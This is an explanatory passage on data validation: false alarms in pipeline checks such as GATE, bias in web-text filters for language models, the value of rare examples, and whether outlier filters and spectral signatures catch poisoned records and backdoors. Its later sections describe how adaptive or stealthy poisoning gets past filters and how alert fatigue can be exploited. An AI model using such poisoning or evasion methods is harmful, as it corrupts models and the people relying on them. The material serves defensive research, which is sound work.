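Later measurements from security work are similar. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of a real security operations centre where analysts received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts, or about 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 27% were attempted attacks that failed, and 49% correctly matched a rule but had a business reason. These alerts weren't mistakes, but whether they count as false alarms depends on what the analyst was supposed to find.

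The bank's engineer may be in a better position than a security analyst, because broken data can be far more common than break-ins. How common it is depends on whether she counts columns or days. In a table of 20,000 columns, only a tiny share may break on a given day, even though nearly every day has at least one broken column. A useful alarm has to identify the days when the damage affects the model.

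### GATE and the Instagram study

Shankar and colleagues designed a check called GATE to do this and tested it on two of Instagram's pipelines, the chains of programs that collect data, retrain models and put them into use. The models estimate how likely a user is to click on a recommended item. Each pipeline had at least 20,000 features. The data covered 5 June to 5 July 2022 for one pipeline and 15 July to 15 August for the other, according to *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), the conference version of the study.

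A day counted as a failure if the model's prediction error rose too far above its seven-day average, if its predicted probabilities no longer matched what users did, or if clicks fell too far. Failures had three levels of severity, and an engineer checked that they were problems that needed fixing. Depending on the level, 17% to 33% of days were failures in the first dataset and 44% to 59% in the second.

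This definition sensibly excludes harmless faults, since a model usually still performs well when an unimportant feature is missing. But it may include days when performance fell for another reason, such as a real change in what people wanted to click on.

GATE's main idea is to avoid counting one event many times. Data scientists often derive many features from one log, for example whether a user watched a video for at least one second, two seconds or five seconds. These features rise and fall together, so a check on each of them separately will raise several alarms for a single cause. GATE works in three steps:

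1. It takes about a month of past daily summaries and measures how closely the features move together. It treats the features as points in a network, with stronger links between more closely related ones, and uses a method called spectral clustering to divide the network into groups.
2. Each day it computes six statistics for every feature: the five column statistics described earlier, such as completeness and the mean, and the Wasserstein distance from the day before. It turns them into z-scores against the past week, ignores the signs, and averages them within each group.
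3. It compares the day's list of group averages with those of the most similar earlier days that were not failures. If the average distance is too large, it raises one alarm for the whole day.

In a group of 100 features with normally distributed z-scores, the average absolute z-score is about 0.8 on an ordinary day. If one feature breaks and its z-score jumps to 15, the group's average rises only to 0.94. If all 100 z-scores reach 4, the average rises to 4. GATE therefore responds much more to broad changes than to isolated ones. This suits the purpose of the study, but it might also help an attacker who altered one column of a large group.

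The researchers compared the methods' precision at the threshold where each caught 90% of the failures. The baseline was an earlier nearest-neighbour method, which also compares each day's statistics with those of previous days but gives every feature equal weight. On average, GATE's precision was 2.9 times the baseline's on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second. GATE had the highest precision throughout, although a test based on the Wasserstein distance alone matched it at one severity level in each dataset.

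The gain on the second dataset was smaller partly because precision had less room to improve. A detector that raises an alarm every day has a precision equal to the failure rate, which was about half on that dataset, so no method could do much more than double it. On the first dataset, a gain of 2.9 times implies that, on average, no more than about a third of the baseline's alarms were real. At the mildest severity level, raising an alarm every day would have been almost as precise.

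The researchers also averaged precision over all thresholds. By this measure, their best method scored 2.3 times the baseline on the first dataset, but on the second the baseline scored higher, and GATE reached 90% of the baseline's score.

All of these ratios are based on few failures. At the highest severity level, the first dataset had only about five, so catching 90% of them meant catching all of them. A single failure that barely showed in the data could force the threshold down and add many false alarms. The researchers could find the 90% threshold only because they already knew which days were failures, but an engineer has to set the threshold in advance.

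The study covers two pipelines at one company during one summer, so it doesn't include Black Friday or Christmas, and nobody was trying to deceive the check. It is good evidence that grouping related features can cut false alarms in a very wide table, but it doesn't show how well GATE would work elsewhere or against attacks.

GATE also helped engineers find out why one model had been performing badly for several days. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most had at least one abnormal statistic, so a list of abnormal features didn't help. But the most abnormal group contained many features related to audio, which pointed to a bug in the app's sound.

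### Why engineers stop reading alarms

Before GATE, Meta's engineers used a rule that raised an alarm when a feature's completeness fell by more than 30%. For simplicity, they preferred the same limit for every feature, even those whose completeness varied a lot from day to day. This rule raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. Some got better precision by adjusting the limits by hand, but this took months, and the best limit varied greatly from one dataset to another. The engineers eventually abandoned the method.

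Trouble with false alarms seems to be common. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers who worked on products such as chatbots, self-driving cars and financial software. When the engineers talked about errors in data, they raised false alarms more often than any other problem. The large number of alarms led to alert fatigue, in which people ignore alarms or switch them off, and so may miss a real fault.

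An engineer who worked on recommendations said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one in years that had been worth getting up for at night. At an advertising company, new staff dreaded their first on-call shift so much that the team began to schedule people in pairs. None of the 18 interviewees said their company had found a way to set alarms that were neither too sensitive nor too lax. The interviews illustrate the problem but can't establish how common it is, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online forums and didn't count alarms.

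*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes the same thing happening at Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects figures on infections, hospital admissions and deaths. Alarms based on rolling z-scores produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. The reviewers stopped using them and went back to checking charts by hand, guided partly by the news. On a day with few alerts, they couldn't tell whether the data were fine or the limits were badly set.

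Even a large reduction in alarms may leave too many for people to read. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a cloud-computing system that raised about 300,000 alerts a day. A filter cut this by 95%, but that left about ten alerts every minute, so the researchers added a second program to decide which ones needed an engineer.

Attackers can also exploit alert fatigue. Axelsson mentions old advice to burglars to break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and less likely to react. Someone who wants to slip bad records into a dataset could similarly wait until the check is raising many false alarms, or set off harmless alarms until the engineers turn the check off.

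### Setting a threshold from the two costs

A false alarm takes up staff time. If the check automatically blocks retraining, a false alarm also keeps an older model in use. Some companies switch to a simpler backup model, which may be less accurate. At Meta, blocking too often would soon have left the models out of date.

Blocking too little data lets a model learn from broken data. Its predictions may then stay bad after engineers repair the data, because the model was fitted to the faulty data. The usual test on held-out records may not reveal this, since those records often contain the same fault. *Auto-Validate by-History* cites a case at Google in which fixing one data problem in an app store's recommendation model raised app installations by 2%.

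*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review published in November, still lists a principled way of balancing sensitivity against false alarms as an open problem. The arithmetic is simple if you know the costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the extra cost of missing a bad batch instead of catching it. The expected cost per batch is then

(1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate × F + prevalence × (1 − detection rate) × M

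Suppose the bank estimates F at $500 and M at $50,000, and one batch in 1,000 is bad. The engineer has tried three limits on past data. The results below are invented, and the costs are per 1,000 batches.

| Limit | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Missed batches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 5% | 90% | $24,975 | $5,000 | $29,975 |
| Medium | 1% | 75% | $4,995 | $12,500 | $17,495 |
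| Strict | 0.1% | 50% | $500 | $25,000 | $25,500 |
| No check | 0% | 0% | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The medium limit is cheapest. The loose limit would be cheapest if a missed batch cost $500,000, and the strict limit would be cheapest if it cost $5,000. At $5,000, the loose limit would cost about five times as much as having no check.

By the same reasoning, an alarm on a single batch is worth acting on if the probability that the batch is bad exceeds F / (F + M), which is about 1% here. The loose limit has a precision of 1.8%, so acting on all of its alarms is better than ignoring them all. But the medium limit catches most of the same bad batches. Going from medium to loose adds about 40 alarms per 1,000 batches, and only 0.4% of those are real, which is below the 1% threshold, so the extra alarms aren't worth acting on.

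The formula assumes that somebody investigates every alarm. If the staff have time for only about ten investigations per 1,000 batches, they can look into nearly every alarm with the medium limit. With the loose limit they get about 51 alarms, and if they pick one in five at random, they find only 18% of the bad batches. The total cost rises to about $46,000, close to the cost of having no check. So an engineer who sets a loose limit to be safe may catch fewer faults.

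### Getting more out of each alarm

If staff time is the main constraint, ranking may work better than a fixed limit. Joshi and colleagues replaced the alerts with a list sorted by how far each data point departed from what the reviewers expected. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the remaining items no longer seem worth checking. In a three-month trial on up to five million data points a day, they measured a 54-fold increase in review speed over the old approach. That approach had by then become mostly manual searching, and only a few people reviewed the data, so other teams shouldn't expect the same gain.

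Ranking helps only if stranger items are more likely to be real problems. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) found this pattern when it looked for unusual treatment decisions in past hospital records. The share of useful alerts rose from 25% for the weakest outliers to 66% for stronger ones. The researchers did not test the alerts on a working ward, where interruptions and fatigue might have changed how doctors responded.

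Another option is to wait for confirmation. *MEDIC* (2025) describes a system for spotting faulty equipment in particle-physics experiments, which wrongly flags about 18% of the stretches of data it examines. The paper proposes raising an alarm only after several flags in a row. If the errors were independent, requiring three would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.18³, or about 0.6%. The stretches overlap, though, so one fluctuation can affect several of them and the real reduction will be smaller. With daily retraining, a model may also have learned from two bad batches before the third daily flag raises an alarm.

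None of these methods measures how often an engineer's own alarms are right. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes a way to estimate this for checks on software updates rather than data. After each alarm, a program examines what engineers did next. For example, if they withdrew an update because of the alarm but later released the same update again, the alarm was probably false. The program uses such evidence to estimate each check's precision and recall, and reports the worst checks to their owners. Engineers can also test a proposed check on the past 30 days of data, including known incidents, before they switch it on.

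The bank could do this for broken files, because it receives some every year and eventually learns which they were, but not for poisoned files if it has never knowingly received one. The engineer would have to guess how common poisoned files are, and an attacker who knows about the check can lower its detection rate after the engineer has measured it.

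## Which legitimate data do automatic filters throw away?

A false-alarm rate is an average over all legitimate data, so it can be low even when the rate for a small group is much higher. Suppose the bank checks applicants' monthly incomes, and its reference data come from 9,500 salaried employees and 500 seasonal workers, such as fruit pickers. Incomes follow a bell curve with a mean of 4,000 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 400 for employees and 1,200 for seasonal workers. The standard deviation for all 10,000 people together is 473, so a limit of three standard deviations from the mean flags any income below 2,580 or above 5,420. Every record below is correct.

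| | Records | Flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 9,500 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Seasonal workers | 500 | 118 | 24% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 122 | 1.2% |

Seasonal workers make up 5% of the applicants but receive 97% of the flags. An engineer who looks only at the 1.2% rate in the bottom row could miss this. The limit suits the employees because most of the data used to set it came from them. The modified z-score doesn't help much, because the median and the MAD also depend mainly on the majority. With its usual limit of 3.5, it flags 23% of the seasonal workers.

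Deleting the flagged records makes the problem worse next time. The remaining incomes have a standard deviation of only 418, and a profile built from them would flag 30% of next year's seasonal workers.

### Filters for web text

Developers of language models face this problem on a huge scale. Much of their training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which they filter to remove spam, pornography and abuse. Some filters delete any page that contains a listed word. Others, called quality classifiers, score how closely a page matches a profile of supposedly good writing, based on reference text such as Wikipedia.

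*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is an early audit of C4, a collection that Google used to train its T5 model. C4's makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. According to a program that guesses a text's dialect, this filter removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages sorted by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

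The dialect figures are less certain than they look. Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to check C4 pages the same program had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages that the program rated 50% to 60% likely to contain it, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names. The 42% is therefore the rate for a mixture of African American writing and pages that merely share some of its vocabulary, and the rate for the writing alone could be higher or lower.

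In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages, then ran it on 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher.

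Each of these effects was modest. A school's average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. All the school and neighbourhood measures together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The scores also did not track accuracy, as their distribution was nearly the same for articles from reliable and unreliable news sites.

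Both audits examined filters that are now several years old, but newer filters show similar patterns. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on web pages, and 13 gave lower average scores to African American Language than to White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, so using Wikipedia can't alone explain the lower scores. The dialect program assigned 0.03% of pages to African American Language in FineWeb, a large collection of web text, but 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only the most educational pages. A review from May 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still describes quality filtering as removing minority dialects and languages with little text online.

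Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters and found large differences in how often they flag mentions of different groups. The C4 word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, against 48.5% for cisgender people, and 61.4% of those that mentioned women, against 47.3% for men. It flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, whereas a toxicity classifier flagged 8.1% of the same sentences. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

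These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. If the filters flagged ten out of a thousand sentences about some group, and the word list flagged all ten, its rate would be 100%. The audit is good evidence that the choice of filter determines which groups' mentions are removed, but it doesn't show what share of all mentions a filter removes. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) comes closer to measuring that share for named entities, such as people and places. Filters based on similarity to reference documents removed between 11.2% and 44.6% of the mentions in its sample, and one word list removed between 1% and 4.2%. The quality filters still left most of the toxic text in place.

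### Patients whose normal readings look abnormal

Medical data show the same imbalance between individuals. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) applies the modified z-score to three public sets of patient records. In intensive-care records from a sepsis-prediction contest, this method flagged 4.8% of the average patient's readings but 37.2% of the most-flagged patient's. Among 12 people with diabetes, the average was 11.9% and the highest was 19.3%. Nobody had tampered with these readings, and many of the flagged ones may have been real signs of illness.

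The usual remedy is to add unusual patients to the reference data so that the detector stops flagging them. ROAST suggests that this may make attacks easier to miss. The paper tests a nearest-neighbour detector, trained on data from all 12 diabetes patients, against a simulated attacker who raises glucose readings, which could lead a treatment system to recommend too much insulin. The detector missed more of the false readings for a patient whose glucose was naturally high than for one whose glucose was usually normal. When the reference data already include high readings, a false high reading has close neighbours and therefore looks ordinary.

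Their method, ROAST, instead simulates attacks on every patient, divides the patients into two clusters by how much the attack changes their readings, and trains the detector only on the less affected cluster. It also adds some adversarial examples from those patients, because a detector trained only on very regular patients may flag too much. In the main test, the detection rate was on average 16% higher than with training on all patients' ordinary data. For the more vulnerable patients, whom the method leaves out of training, the average detection rate over all attacks and detectors rose from 65% to 71%.

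That result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the method changes several things at once. Against one of the stronger attacks, ROAST scored 62%, slightly below the 65% of a detector trained on everyone's data plus adversarial examples. None of the attackers knew about the detector, though some had full knowledge of the prediction model.

The paper also doesn't show whether the excluded patients get more false alarms, because it gives detection rates for each cluster but precision only for all patients together. In one test, the precision of the nearest-neighbour detector fell from 60% to 39%. Four of the five detectors had settings that flag about half of their own training data. If those data are all legitimate, as in the comparison without adversarial examples, similar patients can expect false alarms on about half of their readings, which is far too many for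 real monitoring.

### What a model loses with its rare examples

Models often can't do without the legitimate data that filters throw away, and Feldman (2019) explains why in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. He treats data as a mixture of many small subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from below. In a long-tailed distribution, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset contains many subpopulations with only one example each.

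Some of these single examples are useful. If a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, similar cases will turn up again, and a model that has learned the example will get them right. Others come from subpopulations so rare that they will probably never appear again. With only one example of each, nobody can tell the two kinds apart. A learning method that ignores all single examples therefore loses the useful ones too, and so does a filter that deletes them.

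Feldman calculates how much a model's error rate rises when it fails to learn examples that are the only one from their subpopulation. The calculation uses 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and failing to learn these examples adds about 7 percentage points.

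To test the theory on real data, researchers needed a measure of how much a model memorises an example:

memorisation = chance of a correct answer if the example is in the training data − chance if it is left out

If a model labels a photo correctly 90% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, the photo's memorization score is 0.7. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated these scores for the ImageNet photo collection by training 2,000 models on random subsets. About 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. For each of 1,298 test images, about 2.6% of the test set, accuracy depended heavily on a single training image.

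Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found in three text tasks that removing the most memorised examples hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. In film reviews, the most memorised examples often mixed praise and criticism, such as a negative review that praises the actors.

In *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), removing the most typical ImageNet photos hurt accuracy more than removing the most atypical ones. This seems to conflict with the previous experiment, but the two used different measures, and this one compared atypical photos with typical ones rather than with a random selection. Rare examples can be worth keeping even if common ones contribute more to average accuracy.

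Average accuracy can also hide losses in small classes, because gains in larger ones offset them. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suppressed memorisation while training a model on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few photos. The model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 examples, while some larger classes improved. A filter that removes rare cases could have a similar effect.

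### The case for filtering

Developers filter training data because it usually produces better models. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model did consistently better after further training on filtered Romanian web text than on unfiltered text. The gain depends on how developers define quality. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) compared filters for German. One improved accuracy on standard tasks, but another that selected text resembling textbooks did no better than using no filter.

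Feldman and Zhang's figures also support filtering to some extent, since removing a random third of ImageNet lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points. When much of the data is spam or has wrong labels, removing the bad data may well be worth losing some good examples. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorising can hurt a model if too many labels are wrong.

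But these gains are measured on benchmarks, and Deas and colleagues point out that common language benchmarks, such as academic exams and video captions, are unlikely to contain African American Language. A filter could remove nearly all of it from the training data without lowering the benchmark score. To find out how much the filter hurts performance, developers have to test the model separately on the groups whose data they removed.

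### Alternatives to deletion

The bank could quarantine flagged records, keeping them on file but out of training. Until somebody releases them, the model loses as much as it would if they were deleted. But the bank can undo a mistake, and the engineer can count how many records she has set aside from each group of people. In the income example, she would quickly see the problem with seasonal workers.

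Down-weighting keeps the flagged records in training but reduces their influence. With a weight of 0.2, the 118 flagged seasonal workers would count as about 24 records. Faulty flagged records would lose influence too. This is a compromise, because Feldman's argument still holds and the engineer can't tell from a single odd example whether it should get full weight or none. If a rare case has only one example, a fifth of the usual weight may be too little for the model to learn it.

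Human reviewers can use context that a filter doesn't. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The 500-sentence sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure doesn't measure the filters' usual precision. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences.

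The word list removed about 30 million pages from C4. Reviewing them all at a minute each would take one person about 250 working years. A reviewer can instead check a random sample of 400 flagged pages from each group, which is enough to estimate the share of wrong flags in that group to within about five percentage points.

The last option is to set a threshold for each group. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) does this for languages, keeping the top-scoring 10% of web text in each one so that languages with low scores overall stay in the dataset. If the bank gives each group its own limit of three standard deviations, employees can earn between 2,800 and 5,200 without being flagged, and seasonal workers between 400 and 7,600. The table compares this with the shared limit and shows how often each would catch a fault that adds 2,500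 to an income.

| | Employees | Seasonal workers |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, shared limit | 0.04% | 24% |
| False alarms, separate limits | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Faults caught, shared limit | 99.7% | 82% |
| Faults caught, separate limits | 99.9% | 18% |

Separate limits equalise the false alarms, but the check now misses most of these faults in seasonal workers' records. Their incomes vary so much that an extra 2,500 often looks normal. To catch more faults without more false alarms, the engineer needs another feature, such as the same worker's income in the same month last year.

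She also has to know which group each person belongs to. The bank can ask applicants about their work, but web pages aren't labeled with the author's dialect, and the program that guesses it is often wrong. Dodge and colleagues consider it infeasible and ethically questionable to determine a page author's identity. Even a reliable label can help an attacker if he can choose it. A fraudster who knows about the separate limits can describe himself as a seasonal worker and report an income of 7,000 without being flagged.

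## Do outlier checks find poisoned training records?

Outlier checks can catch most poisoned records when the attacker hasn't tried to hide them. A few bad records among thousands must each have a large influence on a model to change it, and extreme records usually have the most influence. An attacker who aims only to do damage therefore tends to produce records that stand out.

### Filters built on trusted data

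Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tested outlier filters against an attacker who knew the model and its training data and placed each poisoned record where it would do the most damage. The attacker did not account for the possibility of a filter. The model was a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and picks one of two labels according to the total.

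The filter splits a set of records that people have checked by label and builds a separate detector for each label, for example one that measures a record's distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. It removes any record that scores above the 99th percentile of the trusted records' scores, so it should lose only about 1% of legitimate records. The table shows the model's error rate on new items when the attacker added poisoned records equal to 20% of the training set.

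| | No poison, no filter | Poison, no filter | Poison and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and ordinary emails | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

The filter undid nearly all of the damage for the emails and most of it for the digits, though the error on the digits was still almost twice what it had been before the poisoning.

The trusted sets in these tests were as large as the training sets, at 200 emails and 800 digits. Training the model on only the 200 trusted emails would probably have given an error of about 11% without a filter. A filter is more useful when the trusted records are a small part of the data, but the tests don't show how small that part can be.

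Some attackers can change only the labels, so the records themselves are genuine and lie closer to the legitimate data. When the attacker changed randomly chosen labels in the email data, again at the 20% level, the error rose to 18.0%, and the filter reduced it only to 14.9%. These attacks did less damage without a filter than the extreme records did, but they were harder to detect. Paudice and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off between damage and detectability.

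### A limit on the damage from any attack

Testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a cleverer one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead calculated an approximate limit on the damage from any attack that gets past a given filter. They combined two rules that remove records far from their class centre, which is the average of all records with the same label:

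sphere rule: keep a record if ‖x − μ‖ ≤ r

slab rule: keep a record if |(x − μ) · (μ − μ′)| ≤ s

Here x is the record's list of features, μ is the centre of its own class, μ′ is the centre of the other class, and r and s are the chosen limits. The sphere rule measures the record's distance from μ in any direction, while the slab rule measures it only along the line between the two centres, where a shift matters most for telling the classes apart.

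The limit on damage concerns the model's loss, a penalty that is never negative and grows as its answers get worse. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on all the records that pass the filter, clean and poisoned. Take any other model of the same type and call it θ. The trained model's total loss can't be higher than θ's, and its loss on the clean records can't be higher than its total. For each poisoned record, θ's loss is at most the worst it can have on anything the filter lets through. So, if the attacker adds ε poisoned records for each clean one,

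trained model's average loss on clean records ≤ θ's average loss on clean records + ε × θ's worst loss on any permitted record

Suppose a model with parameters θ has an average loss of 0.03 on clean records and a loss of at most 0.2 on any record the filter permits. If the attacker adds 30 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones, the trained model's average loss on clean records is at most 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. This limit holds whatever the poisoned records look like. The researchers used a program to search for the θ that gives the lowest limit.

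The limit is approximate because it assumes that the loss on training records is close to the loss on new ones, and that the filter doesn't remove clean records the model needs. Feldman's work on rare examples gives some reason to doubt the second assumption, and the filter in the paper's own example removes 30% of the data. The method also needs clean data, so engineers can use it to compare filters in advance but not to certify a dataset they suspect. It doesn't cover neural networks.

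Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed that the filter had the true class centres. On two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish, none of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. Their calculated upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%. But on 25,000 IMDB film reviews, labelled positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

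The researchers attribute the difference to the reviews' 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, most of which are irrelevant to the label. A simplified calculation shows why so many features help an attacker. Suppose normal records have 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A normal record is then about 100 from the centre, because the small deviations add up (√10,000 = 100). If one feature is ten standard deviations from its mean, the distance grows only to about 100.5. A sphere rule that discards 1% of normal records would catch such a record about 5% of the time.

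### When the reference data contain attacks

Nobody knows the true class centres in practice. When Steinhardt and colleagues computed the centres from the poisoned data, they could still guarantee that the two image datasets were safe with up to 5% poison. But with 30% poison, an attack raised the error on the digits to 40%. The poisoned records had moved the centres, which changed the direction of the slab and let through records that the original rule would have removed.

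Reference data can also contain attacks by accident, for example if someone records the wrong start time for an attack and labels its first minutes as normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues simulated this in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026), using recordings from a water-treatment test plant. They trained eleven detectors on normal readings, then retrained them after adding attack readings equal to 1% to 10% of the normal data. They also added random noise to some normal readings, which made little difference. The table gives F1 scores for four of the detectors, on a scale of 0 to 100.

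| Detector | Clean reference data | Worst result with contaminated data |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 88 | 22 |
| Nearest neighbour | 85 | 20 |
| Principal component analysis | 81 | 77 |
| Isolation forest | 73 | 73 |

The two detectors that did best on clean data did far worse than the others on contaminated data. Even 1% of randomly chosen attack readings cut the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 85 to about 34. As with the patients' high glucose readings, an attack reading in the reference data makes similar ones look normal. Principal component analysis and the isolation forest depend less on individual readings. Principal component analysis finds the main directions in which normal data vary and scores a reading by how much of it lies outside them. The isolation forest, however, missed 42% of the attacks even with clean reference data.

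The study may exaggerate the harm to neighbour-based detectors. For most detectors, the researchers randomly split the readings between training and testing, so a test reading could come from the same attack as a reference reading, perhaps moments later, and be almost identical to it. But the test was lenient in other ways, because the researchers set every threshold on correctly labelled data and didn't search for the attack readings that would do the most harm.

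This suggests that the bank's engineer should compare detectors on deliberately contaminated reference data before choosing one. She would need some known bad records to do it.

### Attackers who stay within the limits

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters against attackers who anticipate them. Two were versions of the sphere and slab rules, and a third measured each record's distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. The fourth flagged records that lay outside the data's main directions of variation, and the fifth flagged records that an initial model, trained on all the data, fitted badly.

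Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class, while the attacker added only 3% poisoned data. The researchers ran the filters one at a time and counted an attack as successful only if it substantially raised the model's error against each filter.

| | Poisoned records added | Error without poison | Error with poison and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (spam or not) | about 124 | 3% | 24% |
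| IMDB film reviews | 750 | 12% | 29% |

These five filters stopped all the older attacks that the researchers tried, which did not account for the filters, but they failed against attackers who had adapted to them.

The attacks succeeded partly because poisoned records can make one another look normal. A record with several near-copies has close neighbours, just as the bank's 600 records with an age of -1 did. A first model will also fit a group of similar records better than an isolated record, so the group's loss is low. Rules based on class centres are harder to shift with only 3% of the data, but they accept every record within their limits, and the Enron and IMDB results show that such records can do a lot of damage.

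Koh and colleagues also warn that stronger regularisation, a common remedy, can make a poisoning attack worse. Regularisation limits how much a model can change to fit any single record, so with more of it the model can't fit the few poisoned records without getting more of the others wrong.

These results describe a worst case. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and the models were linear. The poisoned emails were only word counts, which might not correspond to any grammatical text, so a person reading them might have noticed something odd. But datasets that need an automatic filter are usually too large for people to read.

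Later work suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know which filter is in use. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied regression models, which predict a number rather than a label. Their attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence. He expects some kind of check, so he makes each record less damaging to lower the risk of detection, and may add more records to compensate.

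These attacks got past the leading defences for regression, and in some cases a model with a defence did worse than one without. This can happen if a filter leaves the poison in and removes useful records. Many of the defences also require the engineer to specify what share of the data is poisoned. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly selects the subset of records that best fits the model and trains on it. TRIM discards good records if the engineer's estimate is too high and keeps poisoned ones if it is too low.

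Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, which doesn't require that guess. It uses a model that gives a range of uncertainty with every prediction, and it decides whether to reject a record by where its value falls in that range. A surprising value therefore counts for less where the model is unsure. BayesClean did better than earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and the number of poisoned records was large. But the attacker in the study didn't know about BayesClean, so an attacker who adapted to it might do better.

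### Looking for backdoors inside a trained model

A backdoor barely affects a model's error rate on ordinary inputs. Its trigger may be a single pixel, which hardly changes an image's distance from other images, but a model that has learned the backdoor responds strongly to that pixel. Poisoned images may therefore stand out in the model's activations (the numbers its inner layers compute from an input) even if they don't in the pixels.

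Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this idea to clean training data:

1. Train a neural network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the activations R(x) of every image x with that label, taken from one of the network's later layers, and compute their average.
3. Find v, the direction in which these activations vary the most around the average.
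4. Give each image the score ((R(x) − average) · v)², which is high if the image lies far from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, in a number equal to 1.5 times the largest amount of poison expected, and train a new network on the rest.

The method works if the main direction of variation runs from the clean images to the poisoned ones. Let ε now be the poisoned share of a class, and let σ² be the largest variance of either group in any direction. The difference between the two groups adds ε(1 − ε) × (distance between their averages)² to the variance along the line that joins them. If this is much larger than the natural variation, v will lie close to that line. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all of the poisoned images from the clean ones if

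(distance between the averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The averages need to be about 7.7σ apart if 10% of a class is poisoned, 11σ if 5% is, and 24σ if 1% is. The method may work at smaller distances, but under the formula, rarer poison has to stand out more. That could be a problem, because a backdoor may not need much poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models trained on program code, reports backdoors that worked every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

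Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small photos for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 photos with a trigger and a wrong label. The method removed every poisoned photo in 9 of the 16 main tests, and in the worst case it left 57 of 250. Before cleaning, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of test photos with the trigger. A new network trained after cleaning gave such photos the attacker's label at most one percentage point more often than a network trained without poisoned photos. The method failed when they ran it on the pixels instead of the activations.

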